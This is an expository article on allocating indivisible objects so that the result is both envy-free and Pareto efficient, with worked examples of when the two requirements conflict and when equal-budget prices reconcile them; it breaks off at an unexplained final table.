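# Allocating indivisible objects without envy and without waste: when both are possible

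## The two requirements and why indivisibility matters

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how to share things among people with different tastes. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, traces its mathematical side to Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, who worked in the 1940s on dividing a cake. One can cut a cake anywhere, but a house, a violin or a place on a course has to go whole to one person.

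Economists usually hold a division to two standards. It should be envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share, and Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If goods can be divided into any quantity, a division can meet both standards under fairly mild assumptions. Indivisible objects sometimes make this impossible, and whether they do may depend on a single number.

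### The definitions on one table

An *instance* of the problem consists of the agents (the people or parties receiving objects), the objects, and every agent's preferences. There are n agents and m objects. A *bundle* is any set of objects, including the empty set. An *allocation* divides all the objects into one bundle per agent.

Most of the theory assumes *additive* values, meaning that each agent gives each object a number, zero or higher, and values a bundle at the sum of its objects' numbers. Additive values cannot express that some objects are worth more together. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2020) gives the example of a garage that is worth more with a car. One of Endriss's examples has an agent who values four objects at 5, 23, 10 and 1 separately and at 100 as a set. The advantage of the assumption is that agents have less to report.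 Twenty objects make more than a million bundles, but an additive agent has to report only twenty numbers.

Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, use this instance with three agents and four objects, here labelled w, x, y and z:

| | w | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

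Three of its allocations are enough to tell the definitions apart. The last column gives each agent's value for its own bundle.

| Allocation | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x, y | z | w | 12, 10, 10 |
| Q | w | x, y | z | 10, 10, 10 |
| R | w, x | z | y | 16, 10, 10 |

Let vᵢ(S) be the value that agent i puts on a bundle S, and let Aᵢ be the bundle that agent i receives. An allocation is *envy-free* if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j. P is envy-free. Agent 1 values its own pair at 12, agent 2's bundle at 8 and agent 3's at 10. Agents 2 and 3 each value all three bundles at 10, so they envy no one. Q violates one of these inequalities, because agent 1 receives w, which it values at 10, but values agent 2's pair at 12.

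Each of these comparisons stays within one row of the table, so nobody has to decide whether agent 1's 12 is "more" than agent 2's 10, and multiplying a whole row by seven would change nothing. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, keeps the word "envy" but concedes that it is slightly unfortunate. The test is only whether an agent would gain by swapping bundles, and the agents in the model do not otherwise mind what others have. Thomson credits the idea to the economist Duncan Foley, who published it in 1967, but notes that Jan Tinbergen had already discussed it in a few pages in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest.

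*Proportionality*, an older and weaker standard, requires each of the n agents to get at least 1/n of its own value for everything. In the table this is 10 out of 30, so P, Q and R are all proportional. Every envy-free allocation is proportional. If agent i envies nobody, it values each of the n bundles at no more than vᵢ(Aᵢ), and since the bundles together contain everything, n times vᵢ(Aᵢ) must be at least its total value. Q shows that with three agents a proportional allocation may not be envy-free. With two agents it always is, because an agent that has at least half of its total value values the other bundle at no more than half.

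An allocation is *Pareto efficient*, or efficient for short, if no other allocation is better for some agent and worse for none. P is not efficient, since R gives agent 1 a value of 16 instead of 12 and leaves the others at 10. Q is not efficient either, for the same reason. R is efficient. Under R, every object goes to an agent whose number is the highest in that object's column, ties included, so the three agents' values add up to 36, the largest sum that any allocation of this table can reach. An improvement on R would need a larger sum.

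Efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Endriss points out that giving everything to one agent is efficient if that agent always wants more, because any change would take something away from that agent.

### Too few objects, and objects nobody gets

An efficient allocation always exists, because there are finitely many allocations and any one with the largest total value is efficient. An envy-free allocation may not exist. If a single object must go to one of two agents who both want it, the other agent envies the recipient. The same happens whenever there are fewer objects than agents and every agent wants every object, since some agent gets nothing and envies anyone who gets something.

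Having more objects than agents does not guarantee an envy-free allocation either. In a second instance from Amanatidis and colleagues, agent 1 values five objects at 15, 3, 2, 2 and 6, agent 2 at 7, 5, 5, 5 and 7, and agent 3 at 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Agent 3 can reach a third of its total, about 10.7, only with the first object or with all four of the others. If agent 3 takes the four, only one object is left, so agent 1 or agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 3 takes the first object, agent 1 needs at least three of the remaining four to reach a third of its own total (its best pair is worth 9, just short of 9.33), and agent 2 needs at least two. Together they need at least five objects, but only four remain. So no proportional allocation exists, and hence no envy-free one.

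Handing out nothing avoids envy, because every agent then holds the same empty bundle. Endriss calls such an outcome vacuously envy-free, and it is the reason for requiring an allocation to be complete, meaning that every object is assigned to someone. But a complete allocation can still be wasteful. P is complete, yet it gives agent 1 a value of 12 when 16 was possible without making anyone worse off. Requiring efficiency rules out both problems, since an allocation that leaves a wanted object unassigned is inefficient, because giving the object to someone who wants it lowers nobody's value.

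### Efficiency when objects may be split

The definition of efficiency compares an allocation only with other allocations of whole objects. A stricter version also admits rivals that cut objects up, on the understanding that a fraction of an object is worth that fraction of its value. An allocation is *fractionally efficient* if it survives this larger competition. Fractional efficiency implies plain efficiency, and the converse is false, as two agents and two objects already show:

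| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 |

Let agent 1 hold a and agent 2 hold b, for values of 1 and 2. If they swap, agent 2 drops to 1. If one agent takes both objects, the other drops to 0. No change of whole objects is an improvement, so the allocation is efficient. But suppose agent 1 gives up a in return for half of b. Agent 1 now has half of something it values at 4, which makes 2, and agent 2 has a plus the other half of b, which makes 1 + 1 = 2. Agent 1 has doubled its value and agent 2 has lost nothing. (For a slightly smaller slice of b, both would gain.)

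An allocation has the stricter property, fractional efficiency, if and only if there are positive multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ, one per agent, such that each object goes to an agent i for whom λᵢ times vᵢ(object) is largest. The multipliers act like exchange rates between the agents' private scales of value. Bai and Gölz (2021), in *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations*, credit this test to Takashi Negishi's work of 1960.

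In the example, agent 1 holds a, which requires λ₁ × 1 ≥ λ₂ × 1. Agent 2 holds b, which requires λ₂ × 2 ≥ λ₁ × 4, so λ₂ must be at least twice λ₁. No two positive numbers satisfy both conditions. Allocation R in the larger table passes with all its multipliers equal to 1, which is the same as the earlier column check. If agent 2 had reported its values in units half as large, every number in its row would double, its multiplier would be ½, and the outcome would be the same.

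One half of the proof repeats the argument for R. If the multipliers exist, the allocation maximises the weighted sum of the agents' values over all allocations, including those that split objects, because each object contributes as much as it can. No improvement is possible, because all the weights are positive and an improvement would therefore raise that sum.

The other half, which Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove in full, uses loops of trades. Suppose one agent passes a little of some object to a second agent, who passes a little of another object to a third, and so on until the last agent passes something to the first. Each handover has a ratio, which is the object's value to the giver divided by its value to the receiver. If the product of these ratios around the loop is below 1, the agents can choose the amounts so that everyone in the loop gains. In the two-object example, the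 ratios are 1/1 for a and 2/4 for b, and their product is ½. A fractionally efficient allocation therefore has no loop with a product below 1.

When no such loop exists, the multipliers can be computed from the ratios. Let λⱼ be the smallest product of ratios along any chain of handovers from agent 1 to agent j. (If no chain reaches some agent, the proof adds artificial links with ratios so large that they create no bad loop.) Suppose agent i holds an object o. Following the best chain to i and then handing o to j gives a chain to j with product λᵢvᵢ(o)/vⱼ(o), which cannot be smaller than λⱼ. Rearranging gives λᵢvᵢ(o) ≥ λⱼvⱼ(o), the condition in the test. The argument assumes that no agent holds an object that is worthless to it but that another agent wants, since fractional efficiency rules this out.

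With only two agents, the test depends on the ratio of agent 1's value for each object to agent 2's. An allocation passes if there is a cutoff ratio such that agent 1 gets every object above it and agent 2 gets every object below it. Objects exactly at the cutoff can go to either agent. In the example, b has ratio 2 and a has ratio 1, so giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 fails the test.

### The benchmark: goods that divide

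In an unpublished 1971 paper, David Schmeidler and Menahem Yaari proposed combining Foley's test with efficiency. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, proved that an envy-free and efficient division always exists when all goods are divisible and preferences are strongly monotone and convex. Preferences are strongly monotone if more of any good is always better, and convex if, roughly, an agent who likes two bundles equally well likes any mixture of them at least as much.

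The proof uses an imaginary market in which every agent has the same budget. It requires prices at which, when every agent buys the best bundle it can afford, the purchases add up to exactly the goods available. The general equilibrium theory of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu guarantees that such prices exist under these assumptions. This result depends largely on convexity, which keeps demand from jumping when prices change slightly.

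The resulting division is envy-free because all budgets are equal. Each agent could have afforded anybody else's bundle and chose its own.

It is also efficient. Suppose another division made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Any agent who strictly prefers its new bundle must have been unable to buy it, so that bundle costs more than 1. Every other agent's new bundle costs at least 1, because otherwise the agent could have bought it plus a little extra and done better than it did. The new bundles together therefore cost more than n. But they contain the same goods as the old bundles, which cost n, so no such division exists.

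If objects a and b were divisible, the method would work as follows. With budgets of 1, the prices are 2/3 for a and 4/3 for b. Agent 1 spends its whole budget on three quarters of b, which it values at 3. Agent 2 buys all of a and, with the remaining third of its budget, the last quarter of b, for a total value of 1.5. Agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 2, and agent 2 values agent 1's at 1.5, so neither envies the other.

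When the objects are whole again, both agents still prefer b to a. At any price for b up to 1, both buy it, and at any price above 1, neither can afford it. Demand for b therefore jumps from two to zero, and no price gives it exactly one buyer. This is the step of the proof that fails for whole objects. The argument that rules out envy doesn't depend on divisibility. The argument for efficiency used the "little extra", which isn't available with whole objects, but it still holds if no agent is indifferent between two different bundles. Under that condition, equal-budget prices for whole objects still rule out both envy and waste where they exist, and they do exist for some preferences.

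Thomson's survey proves the theorem for divisible goods but treats indivisible objects without money only briefly. If each agent must receive one object and all agents have the same tastes, someone will get an object they want less than another agent's, whatever the rule. No rule can therefore guarantee an allocation without envy and without waste in every instance, but this leaves open how often such an allocation exists and what makes it possible.

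### Why ask for both at once

Bai and Gölz give a practical reason not to settle for an allocation that is envy-free but wasteful. Agents who notice the waste can be expected to trade it away among themselves, and the resulting allocation may no longer be envy-free.

Allocation P in the first table is an example of this. Agent 1 holds x and y, agent 2 holds z, agent 3 holds w, and nobody envies anybody. If agent 1 trades y for agent 3's w, the result is R. Agent 3 values both objects at 10, so it is no worse off, and agent 1's value rises from 12 to 16. Agent 2 still holds z, which it values at 10, but it now envies agent 1, because it values w and x together at 15.

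A trade that hurts neither party can create envy only in a bystander, so this requires at least three agents. Such a trade lowers no agent's value for its own bundle, so a proportional allocation stays proportional through any number of these trades. For two agents with additive values, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, so two such agents can trade from an envy-free allocation to an efficient one without creating envy.

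With three agents, there may be no allocation that is both envy-free and efficient. The table has only two envy-free allocations, P and the one in which agents 2 and 3 exchange their objects from P. R improves on both, so no allocation of these four objects meets both requirements. But if agent 2 valued x at 0 instead of 5, it would value agent 1's bundle under R at 10, the same as its own, and R would be both envy-free and efficient.

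## When envy-free allocations exist but none of them is efficient

In the four-object table, the trade that removed the waste in P made an agent outside the trade envious. With only two agents, no one is outside the trade, and if their values are additive and an envy-free allocation exists, then some envy-free allocation is also efficient.

### Two agents with additive values

With two agents, each is free of envy exactly when its bundle is worth at least half of its total value for all the objects. If an envy-free allocation is not efficient, some other allocation raises one agent's value without lowering the other's. Both agents still hold at least half of their own totals, so the new allocation is also envy-free. If it is not efficient, the same step applies again. Each step raises the sum of the two values, so no allocation comes up twice. There are finitely many allocations, so the process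 must stop, and it can stop only at an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient.

Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2021), in *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, prove the theorem by exchanging objects until no exchange helps. In one of their examples, agent 1 values objects a, b, c and d at 9, 6, 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1, 2, 6 and 9. If agent 1 holds a and c, and agent 2 holds b and d, each has 11 of its 18 points, so neither envies the other. Exchanging b for c gives each of them 15.

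They also extend the theorem. Each of the two agents has the same number of points to spread over the objects, and an allocation is *maximin* if no other gives the worse-off agent more points. They state that if any envy-free allocation exists, some allocation is envy-free, efficient and maximin. Their proof starts from an arbitrary envy-free allocation and makes improving exchanges, which may not lead to a maximin allocation. Suppose agent 1 values objects a, b, c and d at 9, 4, 3 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 7, 1, 1 and 9. Giving a to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2 yields 9 and 11. This allocation is envy-free and already efficient, so no improving exchange is possible. But giving agent 1 both a and b yields 13 and 10, which raises the minimum from 9 to 10. The statement is still true, and the proof can be repaired by starting from a maximin allocation. If any envy-free allocation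 exists, a maximin one also gives both agents at least half of their points, and improving exchanges never lower the minimum.

The theorem fails under the stricter requirement of fractional efficiency, as another of their examples shows. Agent 1 values the four objects a, b, c and d at 9, 4, 4 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 7, 1, 2 and 8. Giving a and b to agent 1 and c and d to agent 2 yields 13 and 10, which is envy-free and efficient. By the cutoff test for two agents, a fractionally efficient allocation must give agent 1 objects in the order b, c, a, d, stopping at some point. If it stops after c or earlier, agent 1 has at most 8 of its 18 points and envies agent 2. If it stops later, agent 2 has at most 8 of its 18 and envies agent 1. The allocation that gives agent 1 everything but d also has the largest sum of values (25) and the largest product (136), so a rule that maximises either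 would miss the envy-free allocation.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an envy-free allocation exists. Two agents have one exactly when the objects can be split into two parts so that the agents do not both strictly prefer the same part. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2026) give an example with no such split in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*. Agent 1 values four objects at 5, 8, 7 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 4, 7, 8 and 2. No split works because each agent needs two of the first three objects to reach half of its 21 points.

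### A third agent

The four-object table has already shown that with three agents every envy-free allocation may be wasteful. There, only one of the two traders gained from the trade that made the bystander envious. In the next example, both gain. It has two objects of a type x, two of a type w, and one object z:

| | x₁ | x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 101 |
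| Agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 101 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 72 |

An envy-free allocation must give agents 1 and 2 each a value of at least 101/3, which is more than 33. No single object is worth that much to them, and z with one other object is worth at most 31. So each of them needs two of the four x's and w's, which leaves only z for agent 3. Agent 3 values z at 30 and two x's at 40, so neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can hold both x's. The only envy-free allocations therefore give agents 1 and 2 one x and one w each, for values of 50, 50 and 30.

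If agent 1 trades its w for agent 2's x, the value each places on its own bundle rises from 50 to 60, and agent 3 still has z. The result is efficient because every object is with an agent who values it most. But agent 3 now envies agent 1, because it values agent 1's bundle at 40 and its own at 30. This allocation improves on every envy-free allocation, so no allocation is both envy-free and efficient.

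Agent 3 loses nothing in the trade and still values the other two bundles at 42 in total. Before the trade it valued them at 21 each, and now it values them at 40 and 2.

The same example extends to any larger number of agents. Each extra agent values only one object, a new one that no other agent values. An efficient allocation must give each extra agent that object and nothing that the first three want, so the original conflict remains.

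### Two agents and objects that complement each other

The two-agent theorem needs additive values. Suppose that a belongs with b and c belongs with d, as two halves of a pair do. The agents value the possible pairs as follows:

| | {a,b} | {c,d} | {a,c} | {b,d} | {a,d} | {b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A single object is worth 0 to both. Three objects are worth 10 if they include a and b, and 9 otherwise.

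An agent with one object or none envies the other, so each must get two. If the split is {a,b} and {c,d}, both agents prefer {a,b}. If it is {a,d} and {b,c}, both prefer {a,d}. One agent would be envious in either case. The agents prefer different bundles only when the split is {a,c} and {b,d}. Giving {a,c} to agent 1 and {b,d} to agent 2 is therefore the only envy-free allocation, and each agent values their bundle at 3. This allocation is very wasteful, because keeping the matching objects together would give one agent 10 and the other 9.

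With additive values, an agent's values for the two bundles always add up to the same total, so when its own bundle becomes worth more to it, the other becomes worth less. Here the total is 5 under the envy-free split and 19 under the better one, so an agent can triple its own value and still end up envying the other agent.

### When agents only rank the objects

Agents may find it easier to rank objects than to put numbers on them. Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2001), in *Paradoxes of Fair Division*, study what fairness can mean when each agent reports only a strict ranking from best to worst. A ranking determines only some comparisons between bundles. An agent prefers its first and third choices to its second and fourth, since it prefers the first to the second and the third to the fourth. But the ranking doesn't determine whether it prefers its first and fourth choices to its second and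 third.

They call an allocation envy-free only if no agent prefers another's bundle under any preferences over bundles that fit its ranking. Otherwise the allocation is *envy-ensuring* if somebody is envious whatever those preferences are, and *envy-possible* if not. In *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, Bouveret, Endriss and Lang call the envy-free allocations *necessarily envy-free*, and call any allocation that is not envy-ensuring *possibly envy-free*.

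Necessary envy-freeness can be checked by pairing objects. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) show in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* that an agent's bundle is worth at least as much as another under all additive values that fit its ranking if and only if each object in the other bundle can be paired with a different object in the agent's own that it likes at least as much. If the pairing exists, adding up the values of the pairs shows that the agent's own bundle is worth at least as much. If it doesn't, the other bundle has more objects than the agent's own at or above some point in the ranking. The other bundle is then worth more when each object down to that point is worth almost 1 and the rest are worth almost 0.

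To meet this standard, every agent must get its favourite object, since it might care about little else. All agents must also get the same number of objects, since an agent might value them all almost equally. No allocation of five objects between two agents can therefore meet it.

In the first of the paradoxes, three agents rank six objects:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
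| Agent 2 | d, c, b, a, e, f |
| Agent 3 | e, a, b, f, c, d |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 must get a, d and e respectively, plus one more object each from b, c and f. Agents 1 and 2 rank f last, and either might envy the others if it got f, so f goes to agent 3. If b goes to agent 1 and c to agent 2, agent 3 holds its first and fourth choices while agent 1 holds agent 3's second and third, so agent 3 may be envious. The only envy-free allocation is therefore {a,c}, {b,d}, {e,f}. But agent 1 prefers b to c, and agent 2 prefers c to b. If they swap, both get their two best objects, but the trade affects agent 3, who may become envious, just as a trade between two agents affects a third in the example with x, w and z.

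The second paradox is that there may be no envy-free allocation even when no two agents have the same ranking. Suppose agent 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Either agent 1 or agent 2 has to go without a, and that agent envies whoever holds it. Trade reduces envy in this example. If every agent starts with its second choice, each envies somebody. If agents 1 and 3 then swap objects, both get their favourites and only agent 2 is still envious.

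Even when exactly one allocation is both efficient and envy-free, most agents may prefer another. In a third example, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, d, e, f from best to worst, agent 2 ranks them e, f, b, a, d, c, and agent 3 ranks them c, f, e, d, a, b. The only efficient and envy-free allocation gives {a,d} to agent 1, {b,e} to agent 2 and {c,f} to agent 3. It would lose a vote by two to one to {a,b}, {e,f}, {c,d}, which gives agents 1 and 2 their two best objects but may leave agent 3 envious of agent 2. This second allocation also has a higher total score, 31 to 30, if each agent's objects score from six points for the best down to one for the worst.

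In the other paradoxes, envy-freeness conflicts with giving agents equal numbers of objects or with protecting the worst-off. For example, agent 1 may rank four objects a, b, c, d from best to worst, while agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. Both may prefer the uneven division that gives agent 1 {a,c,d} and agent 2 {b} to the even one that gives them {a,b} and {c,d}, since agent 1 may like c and d together more than b, and agent 2 may like b more than c and d together. In an example with nine objects, the envy-free allocation gives one agent its seventh choice, although another allocation gives nobody anything below a sixth choice.

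### Two agents with rankings, and a weaker standard

For two agents, the pairing test reduces to counting. Bouveret and colleagues show that an allocation is necessarily envy-free exactly when each agent gets half of the objects, including its favourite, at least two of its top three, at least three of its top five, and so on. If both agents have the same top three objects, in any order, no allocation can meet this condition, because each agent needs two of the three. According to *Maximin Envy-Free Division of Indivisible Items* (Brams, Kilgour and Klamler, 2015), when the number of objects is even and rankings are strict, a necessarily envy-free allocation exists if and only if the agents' top k objects are never the same set for any odd k. For random rankings, the probability that one exists tends to 1 as the number of objects grows.

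The two-agent theorem also holds for rankings. If a change to an envy-free allocation is certain to leave both agents at least as well off, each keeps at least half of its total value under any values that fit its ranking, so the change creates no envy. In one example, agent 1 ranks eight objects in the order a to h, and agent 2 ranks them h, e, d, g, f, a, b, c. Giving a, b, c and e to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2 is envy-free but wasteful, because both agents would prefer to exchange e for d. The allocation after the exchange is still envy-free.

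The 2001 article went further and stated that two agents always have an efficient and envy-free division unless they rank all bundles identically. That is too strong, because agents with values 5, 8, 7, 1 and 4, 7, 8, 2 disagree about whether b is better than c but still have no envy-free allocation. The relevant disagreement is about whether a bundle is better than its complement (the objects left over). Brams and Fishburn (2000) were more careful in *Fair division of indivisible items between two people with identical preferences*, writing that such divisions "can often be achieved".

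The weaker standard, which requires only that no agent be certain to envy another, is much easier to meet. Suppose that n agents have k different favourites among them. At most k agents can get their favourite, and each of the others needs at least two objects, because with only one it would be sure to envy whoever holds its favourite. Meeting the standard therefore takes at least 2n − k objects. Bouveret and colleagues prove that this number is also enough, using a procedure in which the agents who miss out on their favourites pick once in order and then once more in reverse order. The same number is enough even if the allocation must also be efficient in the sense that no other allocation is certain to improve on it.

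This guarantee is weak, however. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one agent ranks A above B above C above D and receives one object of each kind, while a second agent gets three A's and a third gets five B's. The first agent does not envy the second if its four objects are worth about the same to it, and does not envy the third if A is worth far more than B. But no single set of values keeps it from envying either agent, because it must value A at less than one and a half B's to avoid envying the second and at more than two B's to avoid envying the third.

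### What numbers add to the first paradox

The first paradox rests on a standard that an allocation must meet for every set of numbers. If the agents' actual numbers are available, an allocation only has to be envy-free for those, and more allocations may qualify. Whether the conflict with efficiency remains depends on the numbers. Both sets below fit the rankings in that example:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
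|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps: agent 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Even steps: agent 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Even steps: agent 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Uneven steps: agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Uneven steps: agent 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Uneven steps: agent 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

With even steps, the allocation {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} is both envy-free and efficient. Agent 3 values its own bundle and agent 1's bundle at 9 each, so it is not envious. Agents 1 and 2 each have their two best objects, so they are not envious either. The allocation is efficient because every object is with an agent who values it most.

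With uneven steps, every envy-free allocation is wasteful. No single object gives an agent a third of its total, so each agent must get exactly two. Agents 1 and 2 need more than 12 points, and a pair that includes e or f gives them at most 12, so agent 3 gets e and f, which it values at 13. Agent 3 values a and b together at 17, so it would envy anyone who got both. With a and b split, agents 1 and 2 get at most 18 points each, whereas {a,b} and {c,d} would give them 19 each and leave agent 3 with the same 13. A tiny change in the numbers would not reverse any of these comparisons, so the conflict does not depend on a coincidence.

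The 2026 article by Brams, Kilgour and Klamler also gives a numerical example of this kind. Agents 1 and 2 have the even-step values, but agent 3 values the six objects at 4, 6, 1, 1, 5 and 4, so its favourite is now b. The allocation {a,c}, {d,e}, {b,f} is envy-free and efficient, with values of 10, 8 and 10, which the article credits a reviewer with pointing out. It is not maximin, because other allocations give every agent at least 9. Brams and colleagues use examples like this to argue that envy-freeness should be weighed against efficiency and welfare and not treated as decisive. This example supports only part of that argument, because avoiding both envy and waste lowers the worst-off agent's value by only one point.

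## Conditions on preferences that guarantee both

In the conflicts described so far, one agent lost nothing in a trade but cared about the objects that changed hands. If every agent wants something different, nobody is in that position, and an allocation can easily be both envy-free and efficient. How different their preferences must be depends on the setting, as does whether the difference guarantees both properties or only envy-freeness.

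### One object for each agent

Suppose each of n agents receives exactly one of m ≥ n objects, as when a college assigns rooms, and any leftover objects stay unassigned. If every agent ranks the objects without ties, an assignment is envy-free and efficient exactly when each agent receives its favourite of all m objects.

If every agent holds its favourite object, nobody envies anyone and nobody can do better. Conversely, if someone else holds an agent's favourite, that agent is envious. If the favourite is left over, the agent could swap its own object for it without making anyone worse off, so the assignment is wasteful.

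Both requirements can therefore be met only if no two agents share a favourite. If the rankings are random and independent, as they are when every agent draws every value from one common continuous distribution, this is the birthday problem. The first agent can have any favourite, the second must avoid one object, the third must avoid two, and so on, which gives a probability of

m(m − 1)⋯(m − n + 1) / mⁿ.

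For ten agents and ten objects, this probability is 0.00036. With 100 objects it rises to 0.628, and an even chance requires 69 objects. For n agents and m objects, the probability is roughly exp(−n²/2m) when m is much larger than n, so the number of objects has to grow with the square of the number of agents to keep the probability constant.

The formula also applies when every object must be allocated and there are as many objects as agents, because an agent with nothing would envy the others. Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, drew 1,000 random instances for each of several problem sizes. Envy-free and efficient allocations existed in 231 of the instances with three agents and three objects, 86 of those with four of each and 43 of those with five of each. The formula predicts 222, 94 and 38.

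Envy-freeness alone requires far fewer objects. *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2020) proves that an envy-free assignment exists with high probability if m/n stays above e ≈ 2.718, and with high probability does not exist if m/n stays below it. The paper uses a procedure in which an agent without an object points to its favourite among the objects not yet removed. If nobody holds that object, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the holder gives it up and the procedure removes it permanently. No envy-free assignment can use a removed object, since two agents prefer it to every other object not yet removed and only one of them could have it.

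The number e comes from the average behavior of this process. Let X be the number of objects that are in play and free, and Y the number that agents currently hold. Each step picks one of the X + Y objects at random. If it is free, X falls by one and Y rises by one; otherwise only Y falls by one. The ratio of the average changes is dY/dX = Y/X − 1. Since the process starts with X = m and Y = 0, the solution is Y = X ln(m/X). Y peaks at m/e, when X is also m/e. The process can therefore satisfy about m/e agents at once, which is enough for all n agents if m is larger than en.

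This result does not guarantee efficiency. Suppose two agents both like a best, and agent 1 likes b second best while agent 2 likes c second best. The procedure strikes out a and gives b to agent 1 and c to agent 2. Nobody is envious, but a is left over and either agent would rather have it. The same waste occurs whenever the procedure strikes out an object. With 100 agents and 300 objects, the ratio of objects to agents is above e, but the probability that all 100 favourites differ is less than one in a hundred million.

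### Prices and equal budgets

When agents can receive several objects, an imaginary market gives a more general condition. For divisible goods, equal budgets and market prices always lead to an envy-free and efficient division. The version for whole objects is a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* (CEEI). It consists of an allocation and a price for each object such that every agent's bundle costs at most 1, the budget each agent has, and every bundle the agent strictly prefers costs more than 1.

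Bouveret and Lemaître give this example, in which the last row shows the prices:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Price | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With a budget of 1, an agent can buy any two objects except a and c together, but not three. Agent 1's best choice is a and d, which it values at 17. Agent 2's best choice is b and c, which it values at 14. Each object then has exactly one buyer.

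A CEEI allocation is always envy-free because, as in an equal-budget division of divisible goods, each agent could have bought any other agent's bundle.

The allocation is also efficient if no agent is indifferent between two different bundles. In any Pareto improvement, every agent whose bundle changed would strictly prefer the new one, so the new one must cost more than the old one. This is impossible because the old and new bundles contain the same objects in total and therefore have the same total cost.

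The argument for efficiency can fail when an agent is indifferent between objects. In the first section's four-object table, the envy-free allocation P gives x and y to agent 1, z to agent 2 and w to agent 3. Prices of ½ for x and y and 1 for w and z support it. But P is wasteful, because agent 1 would gain by trading y for agent 3's w, and agent 3 values the two equally. *Efficiency and Sequenceability in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Additive Preferences* (Bouveret and Lemaître, 2016) gives a similar example.

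Under equal-budget prices, no trade can make every participant strictly better off, even with ties. Each participant's new bundle would cost more than the budget of 1, but the original bundles, which contain the same objects, cost at most 1 each. Bouveret and Lemaître use this argument to show that agents can reach any CEEI allocation by taking turns in some order, with each agent picking a favourite among the remaining objects. Some envy-free allocations can't be reached this way.

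### When such prices exist

No equal-budget prices exist for a single object that two agents want. They can also fail to exist when envy-free allocations do exist. In the previous section's example with two x's, two w's and one z, every envy-free allocation left agents 1 and 2 with a trade that would benefit both. An allocation supported by equal-budget prices is envy-free and leaves no such trade, so no equal-budget prices exist in that example.

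For two agents with additive values, equal-budget prices support every allocation that is envy-free and efficient. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, show that these prices can be built from weighted averages of the two agents' values. If each agent's values are scaled to total 1, agent 1 values its own bundle A₁ at ½ or more and agent 2 values A₁ at ½ or less, so some weighted average of these two numbers is exactly ½. Each object's price is twice the average of the two agents' values for it, using the same weights, so each agent's bundle costs 1.

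Suppose agent 1 could afford a bundle T that it likes better than A₁. The prices mix the two agents' values, so if T is better for agent 1 but no more expensive than A₁, agent 2 must value T no more than A₁. Agent 2 would then like everything outside T at least as much as its own bundle. Giving T to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2 would be an improvement, which contradicts efficiency. The argument for agent 2 is the same.

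This works even for allocations that are not fractionally efficient. In an example from the previous section, agent 1 values a, b, c and d at 9, 4, 4 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 7, 1, 2 and 8. The allocation gives a and b to agent 1 and c and d to agent 2, but some allocations that split objects would make both agents better off. The weights are 1/5 for agent 1 and 4/5 for agent 2, and the prices of a, b, c and d are 37/45, 8/45, 12/45 and 33/45. Each agent's bundle costs exactly 1, and any bundle that either agent would prefer to their own costs more.

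With more agents, an allocation can be envy-free and efficient although no equal-budget prices support it:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

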